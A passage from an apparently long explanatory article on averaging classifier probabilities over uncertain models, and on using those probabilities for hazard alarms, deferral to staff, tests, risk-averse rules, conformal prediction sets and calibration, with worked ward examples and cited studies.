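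The κ formula also exaggerates this effect at low thresholds. With *s*² = 16 and a threshold of 0.01, it adds an alarm for every patient whose log-odds are between −12.4 and −4.6. The lower limit found by numerical integration is about −10.25, and at −12.4 the true average is 0.0025, a quarter of the formula's 0.01. The two cases in the table are less affected (the exact averages are 0.819 and 0.127). For rare hazards, it is safer to compute the average numerically.

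Averaging is more useful than changing the threshold on the plug-in probability only when *s*² differs between patients. Suppose one patient has log-odds of 4 with a variance of 16, and another has log-odds of 3 with a variance of 1. The plug-in probabilities are 0.98 and 0.95, but the averaged ones are 0.82 and 0.93. At a threshold of 0.9, the averaged probabilities raise an alarm only for the second patient, which no single threshold on the plug-in probabilities could do.

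The rule about 0.5 doesn't hold for every set of models. If three networks give probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, their average is 0.60, although two of the three are below 0.5. A ward that has been using one arbitrary network, as in the case of patient B, can also gain or lose an alarm at any threshold when it switches to the average, because that network may be far from the centre of the group.

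### One half or the base rate

As *s*² grows, κ approaches 0 and the averaged probability approaches 0.5. This seems wrong for a hazard that affects 1% of patients, because a nurse who knows only that someone is on the ward should put the risk at 0.01. Unlike the correction for noisy readings, the κ formula does not pull the probability towards the base rate.

The average probability depends on the prior, which is the distribution of parameter values that the developers assume before training. A wide prior centred on log-odds of 0 gives an average of 0.5. Centring it on −4.6, the log-odds of a 1% risk, still gives an average of about 0.15 if the variance is 16, because a few high risks raise the average. With that variance, the centre must be about −10.25 for the average to be 0.01. Choosing that centre means assuming that most unfamiliar patients are almost certainly safe, while about 1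 in 200 is more likely than not to be in danger. A very narrow prior around −4.6 also gives an average of 0.01, but choosing it means assuming that every patient has nearly the same risk.

Statisticians disagree about whether averaging improves predictions of rare events. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend it for events such as wars, which occurred in 0.34% of their 303,814 records of pairs of countries. They used logistic regression, a classifier whose log-odds are a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of the inputs. They argue that plug-in probabilities of rare events are usually too low. Their correction to a probability *p* is

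averaged probability ≈ *p* + (0.5 − *p*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × *s*²

In their simulations, which had one input, the corrected probabilities were at least as accurate as the plug-in ones in nearly every case. The correction is a Taylor approximation, and *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) found that such approximations have much larger errors than κ-type formulas. The correction works only when *s*² is small. With *s*² = 16 and a plug-in probability of 0.18, it gives 0.94, although the true average is about 0.37.

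In *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021) tested King and Zeng's method against nine others in simulations with ten inputs. King and Zeng's method was the least accurate in almost all of them. In the worst case, with 500 records, a 5% event rate and inputs that had no real effect, it overstated the average risk by 38.8%. On real records of 440 heart operations, 16 of which led to complications, it overstated the average risk by 30.1%.

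The strength of the inputs' effects probably explains part of the disagreement, since King and Zeng's single input had a strong effect. Puhr and colleagues ran simulations with 500 records and a 5% event rate. When the inputs had no effect, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points for King and Zeng's method and 3.5 for the plug-in probability. When the inputs had strong effects, the errors were almost equal, at 4.8 and 4.7 points.

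Half of the overstatement comes from the model to which Puhr and colleagues applied the averaging. They fitted it with Firth's penalty, a prior that statisticians often use for small samples. In their example, 5 of 100 patients without a risk factor have the event, as does 1 of 5 patients with it, so the plug-in risks are 5% and 20%. Firth's penalty has the same effect as adding half a patient to each of the four groups (with or without the risk factor, with or without the event). This raises the risks to 5.4% and 25%, because half of the added patients have the event. *Bring More Data!* notes that this pull towards 50% does little harm when events and non-events are about equally common, but becomes visible when events are rare.

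The other half comes from averaging over a normal distribution. Suppose a model has only an intercept, and 5 of its 100 training records are hazards. With a prior that treats all log-odds as equally plausible, the exact averaged probability is 5%, the same as the plug-in probability. Replacing the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the plug-in log-odds raises the average to about 5.45%, because the exact posterior has a longer tail towards low risks than the normal distribution does. An increase in a rare hazard's probability after averaging can be partly an artefact of the approximation.

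Developers can preserve the base rate by treating the intercept separately from the weights. Puhr and colleagues keep the weights from Firth's method and refit only the intercept, so that the average predicted risk equals the observed event rate. In their example the risks become 4.9% and 22.8%. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model-Based Regression Standardization* uses the same correction for rare diseases. Ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero but leaves the intercept alone, was the most accurate method in all but one of Puhr and colleagues' simulations. If the inputs are useless, ridge regression gives everyone roughly the base rate instead of 0.5.

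The intercept also needs correcting if the developers trained on a sample with too many hazards. King and Zeng subtract

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (*y*/(1 − *y*))]

where τ is the real base rate and *y* is the share of hazards in the training data. For a balanced training set and a base rate of 1%, this is ln 99, or 4.6.

When developers average over models, the result depends on whether they make this correction before or after averaging. Suppose a patient's log-odds in the balanced model have a mean of 0 and a variance of 16. Subtracting 4.6 first and then averaging gives a risk of about 0.15. Averaging first gives 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, and dividing those odds by 99 gives a risk of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the alarm sounds only if the correction comes first. Correcting first is right if the normal distribution describes the plausible risks for this patient. Averaging first ensures that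 a patient about whom the model has learned nothing gets the base rate.

### Approximating the average

A modern network can have millions of parameters, so no computer can calculate the integral over them exactly. The main approximations are the Laplace approximation, dropout sampling and deep ensembles.

The Laplace approximation treats the posterior as a normal distribution around the trained parameters. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the procedure for a network that someone has already trained:

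1. Choose a prior, usually a normal distribution centred on zero.
2. Measure the curvature of the log posterior at the trained parameters, which is how sharply their probability falls as they move away from those values.
3. Invert the matrix of curvatures to get the variances and covariances of the parameters. A sharp peak means that little variation is plausible.
4. For each new input, calculate how much a small change in each parameter would change the log-odds. Combining these sensitivities with the covariances gives *s*².
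5. Put *a* and *s*² into the κ formula.

The method needs no retraining, but the curvature matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so a network with 10 million parameters would need a matrix with 100 trillion entries. One version reduces the computation by covering only the last layer and keeping the others fixed. Kristiadi and colleagues timed this version on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photos. It took 23 seconds to set up and 1.7 seconds to predict the test photos, compared with 1.2 seconds for the plain network's predictions. A version that covered every layer took 78 seconds to set up and 151 seconds to predict.

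Dropout switches off random units in a network at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on after training. The classifier processes the same input many times, with different units switched off each time, and averages the resulting probabilities. A network trained with dropout needs no changes, but each probability in the average requires a separate pass through the network. The passes can run at the same time if there is enough hardware.

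Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian averaging in a certain kind of model, but later work has disputed that interpretation. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) summarises the objections, including strong sensitivity to the dropout rate and a poor match with posteriors computed by more exact methods. The rate is a particular weakness because, if developers choose it without reference to the training data, how much the predictions vary will depend partly on that choice and not only on what the data leave uncertain.

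A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell start each network from different random parameters and give it the training examples in a different order. They use five networks by default and average their probabilities with equal weight. Training and prediction take about five times as much computation as for one network, and storage takes about five times as much space. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, but this made the results worse, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

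An ensemble gives its members equal weight however much data there is. The Bayesian averaging that MacKay had in mind assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and it puts increasing weight on the best one as data accumulate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that equal weighting can be better when none of the models is true, which is probably the usual case. They add that even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to work well when the kind of input changes.

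Methods that average a few samples also have sampling error. In the case with *a* = −5 and *s*² = 16, the probabilities from individual models have a mean of 0.127 and a standard deviation of 0.25. An average of ten random samples therefore has a standard error of about 0.08. Two monitors that used the same method with different random samples could easily report 0.05 and 0.20 for the same patient. Most of these averages would still exceed a threshold of 0.01, but at a threshold of 0.10, whether the alarm sounded would depend heavily on chance.

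### A limit on confidence far from the training data

Averaging can limit the extreme confidence of ReLU networks on unfamiliar inputs. The small network in the earlier example had log-odds of 2.5*x* − 5 for inputs above 1. Suppose that the slope is uncertain and follows a normal distribution around 2.5. If its standard deviation is 1, the variance of the log-odds is *x*², and if it is 2.5, the variance is 6.25*x*². The κ formula then gives these probabilities of hazard:

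| Input *x* | One network | Slope uncertain by 1 | Slope uncertain by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.99995 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

As *x* grows, the log-odds and their standard deviation grow at the same rate, so κ*a* levels off. The probability can't rise above 0.982 in the third column or 0.831 in the fourth.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar limit for two-category ReLU networks. If only the last layer has a normal distribution over its weights, then confidence on an input scaled up without end cannot exceed

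sigmoid(‖*w*‖ / √(πλ/8))

where ‖*w*‖ is the overall size of the trained last-layer weights and λ is the variance in the direction where the weights are least uncertain. Any positive variance keeps the limit below 1. They tested this on pairs of image categories that are hard to tell apart, with random-noise images at 100 times their normal brightness as the unfamiliar inputs. The plain networks had an average confidence of at least 98.8% on the noise, while the networks with a last-layer Laplace approximation had between 50.6% and 67.5%.

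A limit below 1 may still be too high to prevent a false alarm. In the third column of the table, a faulty sensor that sends a value of 100 would set off an alarm at any threshold up to 0.98. More training data usually reduces the variance of the weights, which raises the limit towards 1. A wider prior lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, as the row for *x* = 3 shows. In the tests on pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, average confidence on ordinary photos fell from 96.3% to 76.4%. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior's width partly by how uncertain it made the network on noise images, so their tests on brighter noise probably favoured the method.

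The proof covers only two categories, and the results with ten were mixed. On noise images at 2,000 times normal brightness, the last-layer method reduced the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%, but the confidence of a network trained on handwritten digits stayed at 99.9%. A Laplace approximation over all the layers of the digit network reduced it to 55.6%.

In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) removed the remaining overconfidence by adding a term that represents infinitely many extra units. The term's variance is negligible near the training data but grows with the cube of the distance from those data. The log-odds grow only in proportion to the distance, so κ*a* falls towards zero and all categories become equally probable. For a yes/no alarm, the probability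 approaches 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.01 every sufficiently unfamiliar input will set off the alarm. That may be too cautious if such inputs usually come from a loose sensor.

Deep ensembles have no such limit. Far from the training data, their average predicted probability approaches the share of networks that predict a hazard. That share is 0 or 1 if all the networks make the same prediction, as they often did in the tests by Grefsrud and colleagues.

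### Averaging in large networks

Language models with billions of parameters are too big for most of these methods in their original form, so recent methods average only over a small added component. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains an adapter for each chosen layer. The adapter is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to the layer's weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, but its adapter may have just 65,536. Bayesian versions of LoRA average over plausible adapters.

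*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared the leading versions on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some adapt the older methods directly, such as an ensemble of ten adapters, dropout within one adapter, or a Laplace approximation around a trained adapter. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for each weight in one of the adapter's two matrices during training. To save parameters, ScalaBL learns them for only a handful of numbers per layer. TFB needs no further training. It adds random noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount that keeps performance on familiar data within a set tolerance.

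All the methods that average over samples used ten samples, so each prediction took ten passes through the whole model. Peak memory hardly increased, because the passes ran one after another. The Laplace version needed far more memory, and the amount grew steeply with the size of the model. Training was comparatively quick, typically taking 5 to 20 minutes per run.

*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the exact curvature needed for the Laplace version is intractable for large language models, so researchers approximate each layer's curvature with the product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For the full layer described above, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million. The paper applies this approximation to an existing model without training an adapter.

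Other recent methods vary the adapter differently. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) switches parts of it on and off at random and averages over ten such patterns. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) collects samples from a random walk through plausible parameter values, so it doesn't have to assume that the values are normally distributed.

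Samplawski and colleagues found that averaging helped most with little training data, and that the averaged and plug-in results became similar as the data increased. This is expected if averaging corrects for model uncertainty. However, adapter methods treat the original weights as certain, so the spread they produce could be too narrow when those weights are a source of error.

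## Deferring, testing and guarding against bad outcomes: when the spread matters

Patients A and B have the same averaged probability, 0.30, but the models' predictions are close together for A and spread out for B. A ward that must act at once and wants the lowest average loss should treat both patients the same way. The spread is useful when staff can learn more before they act, and sometimes when they want to guard against especially bad outcomes.

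### One immediate choice

As before, *p* is one model's probability of hazard and *m* is the average over the plausible models. If an action costs *H* when there is a hazard and *N* when there isn't, its expected cost under one model is *pH* + (1 − *p*)*N*. The ward doesn't know which model is right, so it averages this cost over the models:

average of [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*N*] = *mH* + (1 − *m*)*N*

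*H* and *N* are the same under every model, so only *p* needs to be averaged. Any two patients with the same *m* therefore have the same expected loss for every action, and the same action is best for both. Simeone proves this for any number of outcomes and actions.

Silencing the alarm whenever the models disagree ignores this result. If the ward assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and 4 to a miss, the total loss for 100 patients like B would average 120 if the monitor stayed silent and 70 if it sounded.

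Besides reasonable models and an immediate choice, the proof assumes that costs simply add up from one patient to the next.

### Deferring to a person

As a third option, many systems can pass the case to someone who can check it. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 20, and a nurse, who always finds the right answer, can inspect the patient at a loss of 0.3. The expected losses are 20*m* for silence, 1 − *m* for an alarm and 0.3 for an inspection.

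| Averaged probability | Silence | Alarm | Inspection | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.30 | silence |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | inspection |
| 0.80 | 16.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | alarm |

Silence is cheaper than inspection when 20*m* < 0.3, so the monitor should stay silent below 0.015. An alarm is cheaper than inspection when 1 − *m* < 0.3, so it should sound above 0.7. In between, the nurse should inspect. For any inspection cost *d*, the two limits are

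silence below *d* / C_miss, alarm above 1 − *d* / C_FA

This is a version of Chow's reject rule. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition machine should decline to answer. If every error has a loss of 1, the rule is to decline whenever the highest probability is below 1 − *d*.

The range for inspection extends down to 0.015, and is not centred on 0.5, because a miss carries such a large loss. Without the nurse, the alarm threshold would be 1/21, or about 0.048, where silence and an alarm each have an expected loss of about 0.95. Inspection is therefore never worthwhile if its own loss is more than about 0.95.

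Inspectors also make mistakes. If the nurse overlooks one hazard in ten, the expected loss from an inspection is 0.3 + 2*m*, and the range of *m* in which inspection is the best choice shrinks to between 0.017 and 0.23. The alarm should then sound immediately for patients A and B. Delay has a similar effect if patients in danger get worse while they wait.

Some organisations can't estimate the cost of an inspection but know how many inspections their staff can handle. *ALARM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Franc and colleagues that the best strategy has the same form whether developers set a cost for deferral, a limit on how many cases to defer, or a limit on the error rate among the remaining cases.

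Chow's rule still uses only the averaged probability. An inspection that always reveals the truth is worth the same for patient A as for patient B.

### Paying for a test

The spread matters when a test can show which model is right but not what will happen to the patient. Suppose two patients each have an averaged probability of 0.3. Every model gives 0.3 for the first patient, while for the second, 30% of the models give 1 and the rest give 0. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed event, an alarm is better than silence for both patients, with an expected loss of 0.7.

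For the first patient, the probability is 0.3 whichever model is right, so the alarm's expected loss stays at 0.7 and the test is worth nothing. For the second, the test shows whether the hazard is certain or impossible, so the ward can always choose correctly and the expected loss falls from 0.7 to 0. The ward should therefore accept a loss of up to 0.7 from the test itself. If that loss is 0.3, the test reduces the total expected loss by 0.4.

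The value of a test is the lowest expected cost without it, minus the average of the lowest expected costs after each possible result. The next table applies this to the ward's patients, again with a miss costing 4. Patient C is new, and four of the five models put this patient's risk just above the alarm threshold of 0.20.

| Patient | Probabilities from the five models | Cost without the test | Cost with the test | Value of the test |
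|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.21, 0.21, 0.21, 0.21, 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Patient C's probabilities have about three quarters of the variance of patient B's, but the test is worthless for C because an alarm is the better choice under all five models. A large spread justifies a test only if the best action differs between plausible models.

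An unreliable test can also be worthless. Suppose the test for the patient whose models give probabilities of 0 and 1 is wrong 20% of the time. A negative result then lowers the probability from 0.3 to about 0.10. If a miss costs 4, the ward would not sound the alarm after a negative result, and the test is worth 0.32. If a miss costs 20, the alarm threshold is 0.048, so the ward would sound the alarm after either result and the test is worth nothing.

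Most bedside tests, such as blood tests, give new evidence about the patient as well as about which model is right, so they can be valuable even when the models agree. For patient A, a conclusive inspection is worth 0.70 before subtracting its price, even though the spread is almost zero.

### Value-at-risk

Some decision-makers would accept a higher average loss to avoid very bad outcomes. Value-at-risk is one way to express this preference. For a small probability α, such as 0.05, the value-at-risk of an action is the lowest limit that its loss stays within with probability at least 1 − α. A risk-averse decision-maker picks the action with the lowest value-at-risk.

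Choosing the action with the lower value-at-risk can be dangerous for a yes/no alarm. If the probability of a hazard is 0.03, staying silent causes no loss 97% of the time, so its value-at-risk is 0. Sounding the alarm causes a loss of 1 equally often, so its value-at-risk is 1. The rule therefore leads to silence even if a miss would cause a loss of a million.

Simeone points out that value-at-risk limits how often things go wrong but not how badly. Conditional value-at-risk accounts for severity by averaging the loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. The table gives the probability above which the alarm sounds under each rule when a false alarm has a loss of 1 and α is 0.05.

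| Rule | Threshold if a miss costs 20 | Threshold if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| Lowest value-at-risk | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lowest conditional value-at-risk | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |

All three rules compare the averaged probability with a threshold. For a single patient, the averaged probability determines how likely each outcome is, so even a risk-averse ward that uses one of these measures makes the same decision for patients A and B.

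The spread matters when the same modelling error affects many patients. Suppose 100 patients each have a 0.3 probability of the hazard, averaged across models. If every model gives 0.3 and the outcomes are independent, about 30 patients will have the hazard. If 30% of the models give all 100 patients a probability of 1 and the rest give them all 0, there is a 30% chance that all 100 will have the hazard, and otherwise none will. The expected number is 30 in both cases, but a hospital with 50 intensive-care beds will almost certainly have enough in the first case and has a 30% chance of running out in the second.

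### Prediction sets and the worst-case rule

A prediction set contains outcomes whose total probability is at least 1 − α. The worst-case rule is to choose the action whose highest loss over the outcomes in the set is lowest.

Simeone proves that this rule can always find the action with the lowest value-at-risk. First, if a set contains the true outcome with probability at least 95%, then the cost of the chosen action stays at or below its worst cost within the set at least 95% of the time. Second, consider the outcomes for which the action with the lowest value-at-risk costs no more than that value. By definition, these outcomes have a total probability of at least 95%, so they form a valid set, and applying the worst-case rule to it gives the same value as the limit on cost.

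In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for when the 95% has to hold only on average over all cases. The best sets then give some patients more than 95% coverage and others less, depending on where extra coverage lowers guaranteed performance the least. They also show that, for someone who knows only the sets and their average coverage, the worst-case rule gives the best guarantee against the least favourable distribution.

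They tested this on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four actions. Converted from scores to losses, their table is as follows.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the prediction set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the worst losses are 10, 8, 8 and 6, so the rule selects more testing. If the set contains only "COVID-19", the rule selects quarantine.

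Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss gave the best average score, but it left more than 60% of COVID-19 patients without action. Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced that share to below 10% at α = 0.02, with an average score less than 5% lower.

I think the loss table explains much of this difference. It assigns a loss of 10 to a missed COVID-19 case, only moderately worse than the 6 for needlessly testing a healthy person. If the only possibilities are "normal" and "COVID-19", minimising expected loss means doing nothing until the probability of COVID-19 exceeds 0.43. A hospital that finds the resulting misses unacceptable should first check whether its losses are realistic.

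Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, made the severe mistakes ten times as costly, which lowers that threshold to about 0.06. They also object that the worst-case rule ignores everything outside the set, however disastrous. Their corrected rule minimises

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term counts only if it is positive. Suppose the set contains only "normal" and α is 0.10. The original rule chooses no action. Under the corrected rule, no action has a loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10 and more tests have a loss of 6, so the patient gets more tests.

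With the higher losses, the original rule did much worse as α increased, while the corrected rule remained stable and made almost no critical mistakes. Even so, its average loss was only about the same as that from minimising expected loss. In a second experiment, a simplified driving task using real road images, the corrected rule matched or beat every alternative. Sets may be more useful there because the probabilities, which came from a general-purpose object detector, could have been less reliable.

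*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) applies conditional value-at-risk to the same problem. Its method chooses the action with the lowest average excess loss above a limit, so it accounts for how bad the outcomes outside the set are.

For a yes/no alarm, a set usually contains less information than the averaged probability. Patients with risks of 0.0001 and 0.04 could both get a set containing only "harmless", although a user with a threshold of 0.01 should treat them differently. The best set also depends on how bad each outcome would be for the user, so a set designed for one user may be wrong for another.

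### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction turns the outputs of any classifier into prediction sets with guaranteed average coverage. It needs calibration cases, which are cases with known outcomes that the developers did not use for training. With 99 of them and α = 0.05, the simplest version works like this:

1. Give each calibration case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true outcome.
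2. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.90.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome with a score of at most 0.90, which means a probability of at least 0.10.

A patient with a risk of 0.30 gets a set containing both "hazard" and "harmless", while a patient with a risk of 0.04 gets only "harmless". The guarantee assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that any order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 95% probability that it is among the lowest 95 and the set contains the true outcome. The classifier's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, although poor ones can produce large, unhelpful sets.

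This guarantee is an average over all patients, so a system can meet it and still miss every patient in danger. For example, if 1% of patients are in danger, a system that gives everyone the set "harmless" has 99% coverage.

Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately on hazardous cases, so that the set includes "hazard" for at least 95% of patients in danger. This takes at least 19 hazardous calibration cases, or about 1,900 patients when the base rate is 1%. Developers can also calibrate separately for groups such as children. But as Kiyani and colleagues note, no method can use a finite sample to guarantee coverage for every input without further assumptions.

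Ward staff may care most about the patients for whom the monitor stays silent. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action, so frequent safe alarms can't make up for cases where staying silent is dangerous. Under this requirement, prediction sets no longer always lead to the best possible policy, and cases near the boundary between two actions may need larger sets or a cautious default action.

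The guarantee also fails when new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the system that always gives "harmless" moves from a hospital where 1% of patients have sepsis to one where 12% do, its coverage drops from 99% to 88%. Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem. The small network described earlier gave a hazard probability of 0.99995 to an input far outside its training range. The method above would give this input the set "hazard", with no sign that the input was unusual.

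### Sets of plausible probabilities

A more cautious approach is to keep a set of plausible probability distributions, called a credal set, and choose the action whose worst-case expected loss across the set is smallest. Unlike the averaged probability, this set depends directly on how much is known.

Simeone gives a formula for how wide the set must be to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability. Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients with the same readings, and 2 of them were in danger. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of 0.148 either way, so the risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.168. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 20, the worst expected loss is 3.4 for silence and 1 for an alarm, so the monitor should sound. With 10,000 records and the same 2% rate, the range is 0.005 to 0.035. The worst expected loss is about 0.70 for silence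 and 0.99 for an alarm, so the monitor should stay silent. A monitor that used 0.02 as the probability would stay silent in both cases.

There is at least a 95% probability that the true expected loss of the chosen action will be no higher than the worst case the hospital calculated. A plain estimate gives much weaker protection. Simeone shows that, with plenty of data, a fixed action performs worse than estimated about half the time.

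The drawback is that an unlikely distribution at the edge of the set can determine the decision. The best worst-case policy can also be random, which few hospitals would accept. With 100 records, sounding the alarm for 20 out of every 21 patients, chosen at random, has a worst expected cost of 0.95, slightly lower than that of always sounding it.

### Silencing or escalating uncertain alarms

Some developers of alarm systems silence uncertain cases to reduce false alarms, while others escalate them so that nobody overlooks a hazard. The better policy is the one with the lower expected loss. When the probability of a hazard is 0.5, someone should check the case if the loss from checking is at most half the loss from a false alarm and at most half the loss from a miss. Otherwise, the system should sound an alarm if a miss is worse than a false alarm, and stay silent if it isn't.

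*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (2025) describes a camera system that discards detections with a confidence below 0.5, on the grounds that they are more likely to be false positives and that 0.5 is a common choice. If these scores are true probabilities, discarding them is right only when missing a fire is no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the system should discard only detections below 0.048.

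The wireless sensor in *React or Predict?* also sends nothing in doubtful cases. It classifies each score as alarm, no alarm or inconclusive, according to the error rates the user will tolerate, and transmits only alarms. With a false-positive tolerance of 0.05, the probability of hazard must reach 0.95 to trigger an alarm. This threshold makes sense if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss, or perhaps if each transmission uses scarce power and another reading will soon follow.

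Waiting for more evidence is a middle option between staying silent and raising an alarm. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that alarms based on single video frames made an otherwise accurate detector unusable. Holding back each alarm until several frames confirmed it sharply reduced false alarms with little loss of sensitivity. The extra frames act as a test whose main drawback is a short delay.

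In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) study alerts that security analysts must either investigate or close. They treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so their system escalates every alert with a calibrated probability of attack of at least 0.09. It also escalates "highly uncertain" alerts, those with probabilities from 0.45 to 0.55, regardless of the threshold.

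The safeguard never has an effect, because every alert in that range is already above the 0.09 threshold. It could matter only if the threshold were above 0.45, which requires a miss to be less than 1.22 times as bad as a false alarm. Even then, escalating an alert below the correct threshold would raise the average loss.

In simulation, the rest of the system cut one classifier's misses from 27,400, with uncalibrated probabilities and a threshold of 0.5, to 77, but raised its false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. Calibration and the lower threshold account for the whole improvement. Attacks are probably much rarer in a real security centre than in this data set, which contained at least 32,490, so false alarms would make up more of the total cost there.

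Zhang and colleagues built a home-monitoring system that sends its most uncertain cases to a person. Five AI models describe each video, judge whether anything is abnormal, and then judge again using a list of rules. The uncertainty score combines how much their descriptions differ, how much their reasoning varies, and how likely their judgments are to change. The researchers tested the system on 1,203 videos, deferring the 5% with the highest scores. On the remaining videos, the models were right 84.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% when the system deferred 5% at random.

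That gain of 2.7 points implies that about 70% of the deferred videos would have been misclassified, compared with about 18% under random deferral. If a person judged all the deferred videos correctly, overall accuracy would be about 85%. That estimate is optimistic, because the data set included 91 videos that people also found hard to classify. A person can help when the models disagree about clear evidence, but may do no better than the models when the evidence is ambiguous.

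The best share of cases to defer to a person depends on what that person's time costs. When Zhang and colleagues applied the system to photos of wounds, the best share fell from about 30% to 15% and then to 5% as they raised that cost. However, they chose cases by uncertainty about the label and did not penalize misses more than false alarms. In a home where a missed fall could be fatal, a person should also review some videos that the models classify as probably normal.

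Deferral can reject many correct predictions. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues tested systems that withhold doubtful outputs and trigger a fallback. On network attack data, one system reduced a classifier's errors from 12.3% to 2.3% of all cases, but it withheld 24.5% of the outputs, and only 41% of those were wrong. That system is worth using only if the loss from a fallback is less than 0.41 times the loss from an average error. On data from a metro train's equipment, over 99% of the outputs that another system withheld were wrong, so almost any fallback that causes less loss than an error would be worthwhile.

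When a classifier withholds an output, the system's fallback determines whether an alarm sounds. Zoppi and colleagues describe a car that treats uncertainty as danger and brakes when its obstacle detector gives no answer. A traffic-sign reader can skip an uncertain image if there is still time to recognise the sign and respond. Railway equipment can come to a safe stop after repeated missing outputs. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers need a fallback that keeps it flying without the classifier's answer.

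## Calibration and benchmark tests: single networks against averaged ones

The rules for alarms, inspections and fallbacks compare a probability with a limit, so they work only if the probability is reliable. Researchers check probabilities over groups of cases, because a single patient either develops sepsis or doesn't, and nobody can tell from that one outcome whether the predicted probability was right. Most comparisons of single and averaged networks depend on these group checks.

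### What calibration guarantees

A classifier is calibrated if, for every probability *q* that it outputs,

P(hazard | output = *q*) = *q*

With more than two categories, the same must hold for the whole list of probabilities. The left side averages over all inputs that receive the output *q*, and those inputs can have very different risks.

Simeone proves that calibrated probabilities support good decisions in a limited sense. Among all rules that choose an action from the classifier's output alone, the best is to treat the output as the true probability and pick the action with the lowest expected cost. The proof has four steps:

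1. Take all the patients with output *q*. A rule that uses only the output must treat them all the same way.
2. Because the classifier is calibrated, a share *q* of these patients are in danger. If an action costs *H* for a patient in danger and *N* for anyone else, its average cost in this group is *qH* + (1 − *q*)*N*.
3. Someone who treated *q* as each patient's true probability would calculate the same figure. The action with the lowest calculated cost therefore has the lowest actual cost in the group.
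4. This holds for every value of *q*, so no other rule based on the output has a lower average cost over all patients.

The third step also lets a hospital predict its average cost before it knows any outcomes. The ICLR blog post *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the example of a bank. If its probabilities are calibrated, the bank can set the risk at which it refuses a loan before it sees which customers default.

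But the theorem compares only rules that use the classifier's output, which may contain very little information. For example, the forecaster who gives every patient the base rate doesn't help a ward tell one patient from another. If that rate is 0.01, a ward with an alarm threshold of 0.20 would never sound the alarm, and a ward with a threshold of 0.001 would sound it for everyone. Neither ward can do better with this forecast.

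Discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, can be good even when calibration is bad. ICLR Blogposts describes a hypothetical image classifier that is right half the time and passes the half of the images it is least confident about to a person. The table shows three ways the classifier could assign confidence.

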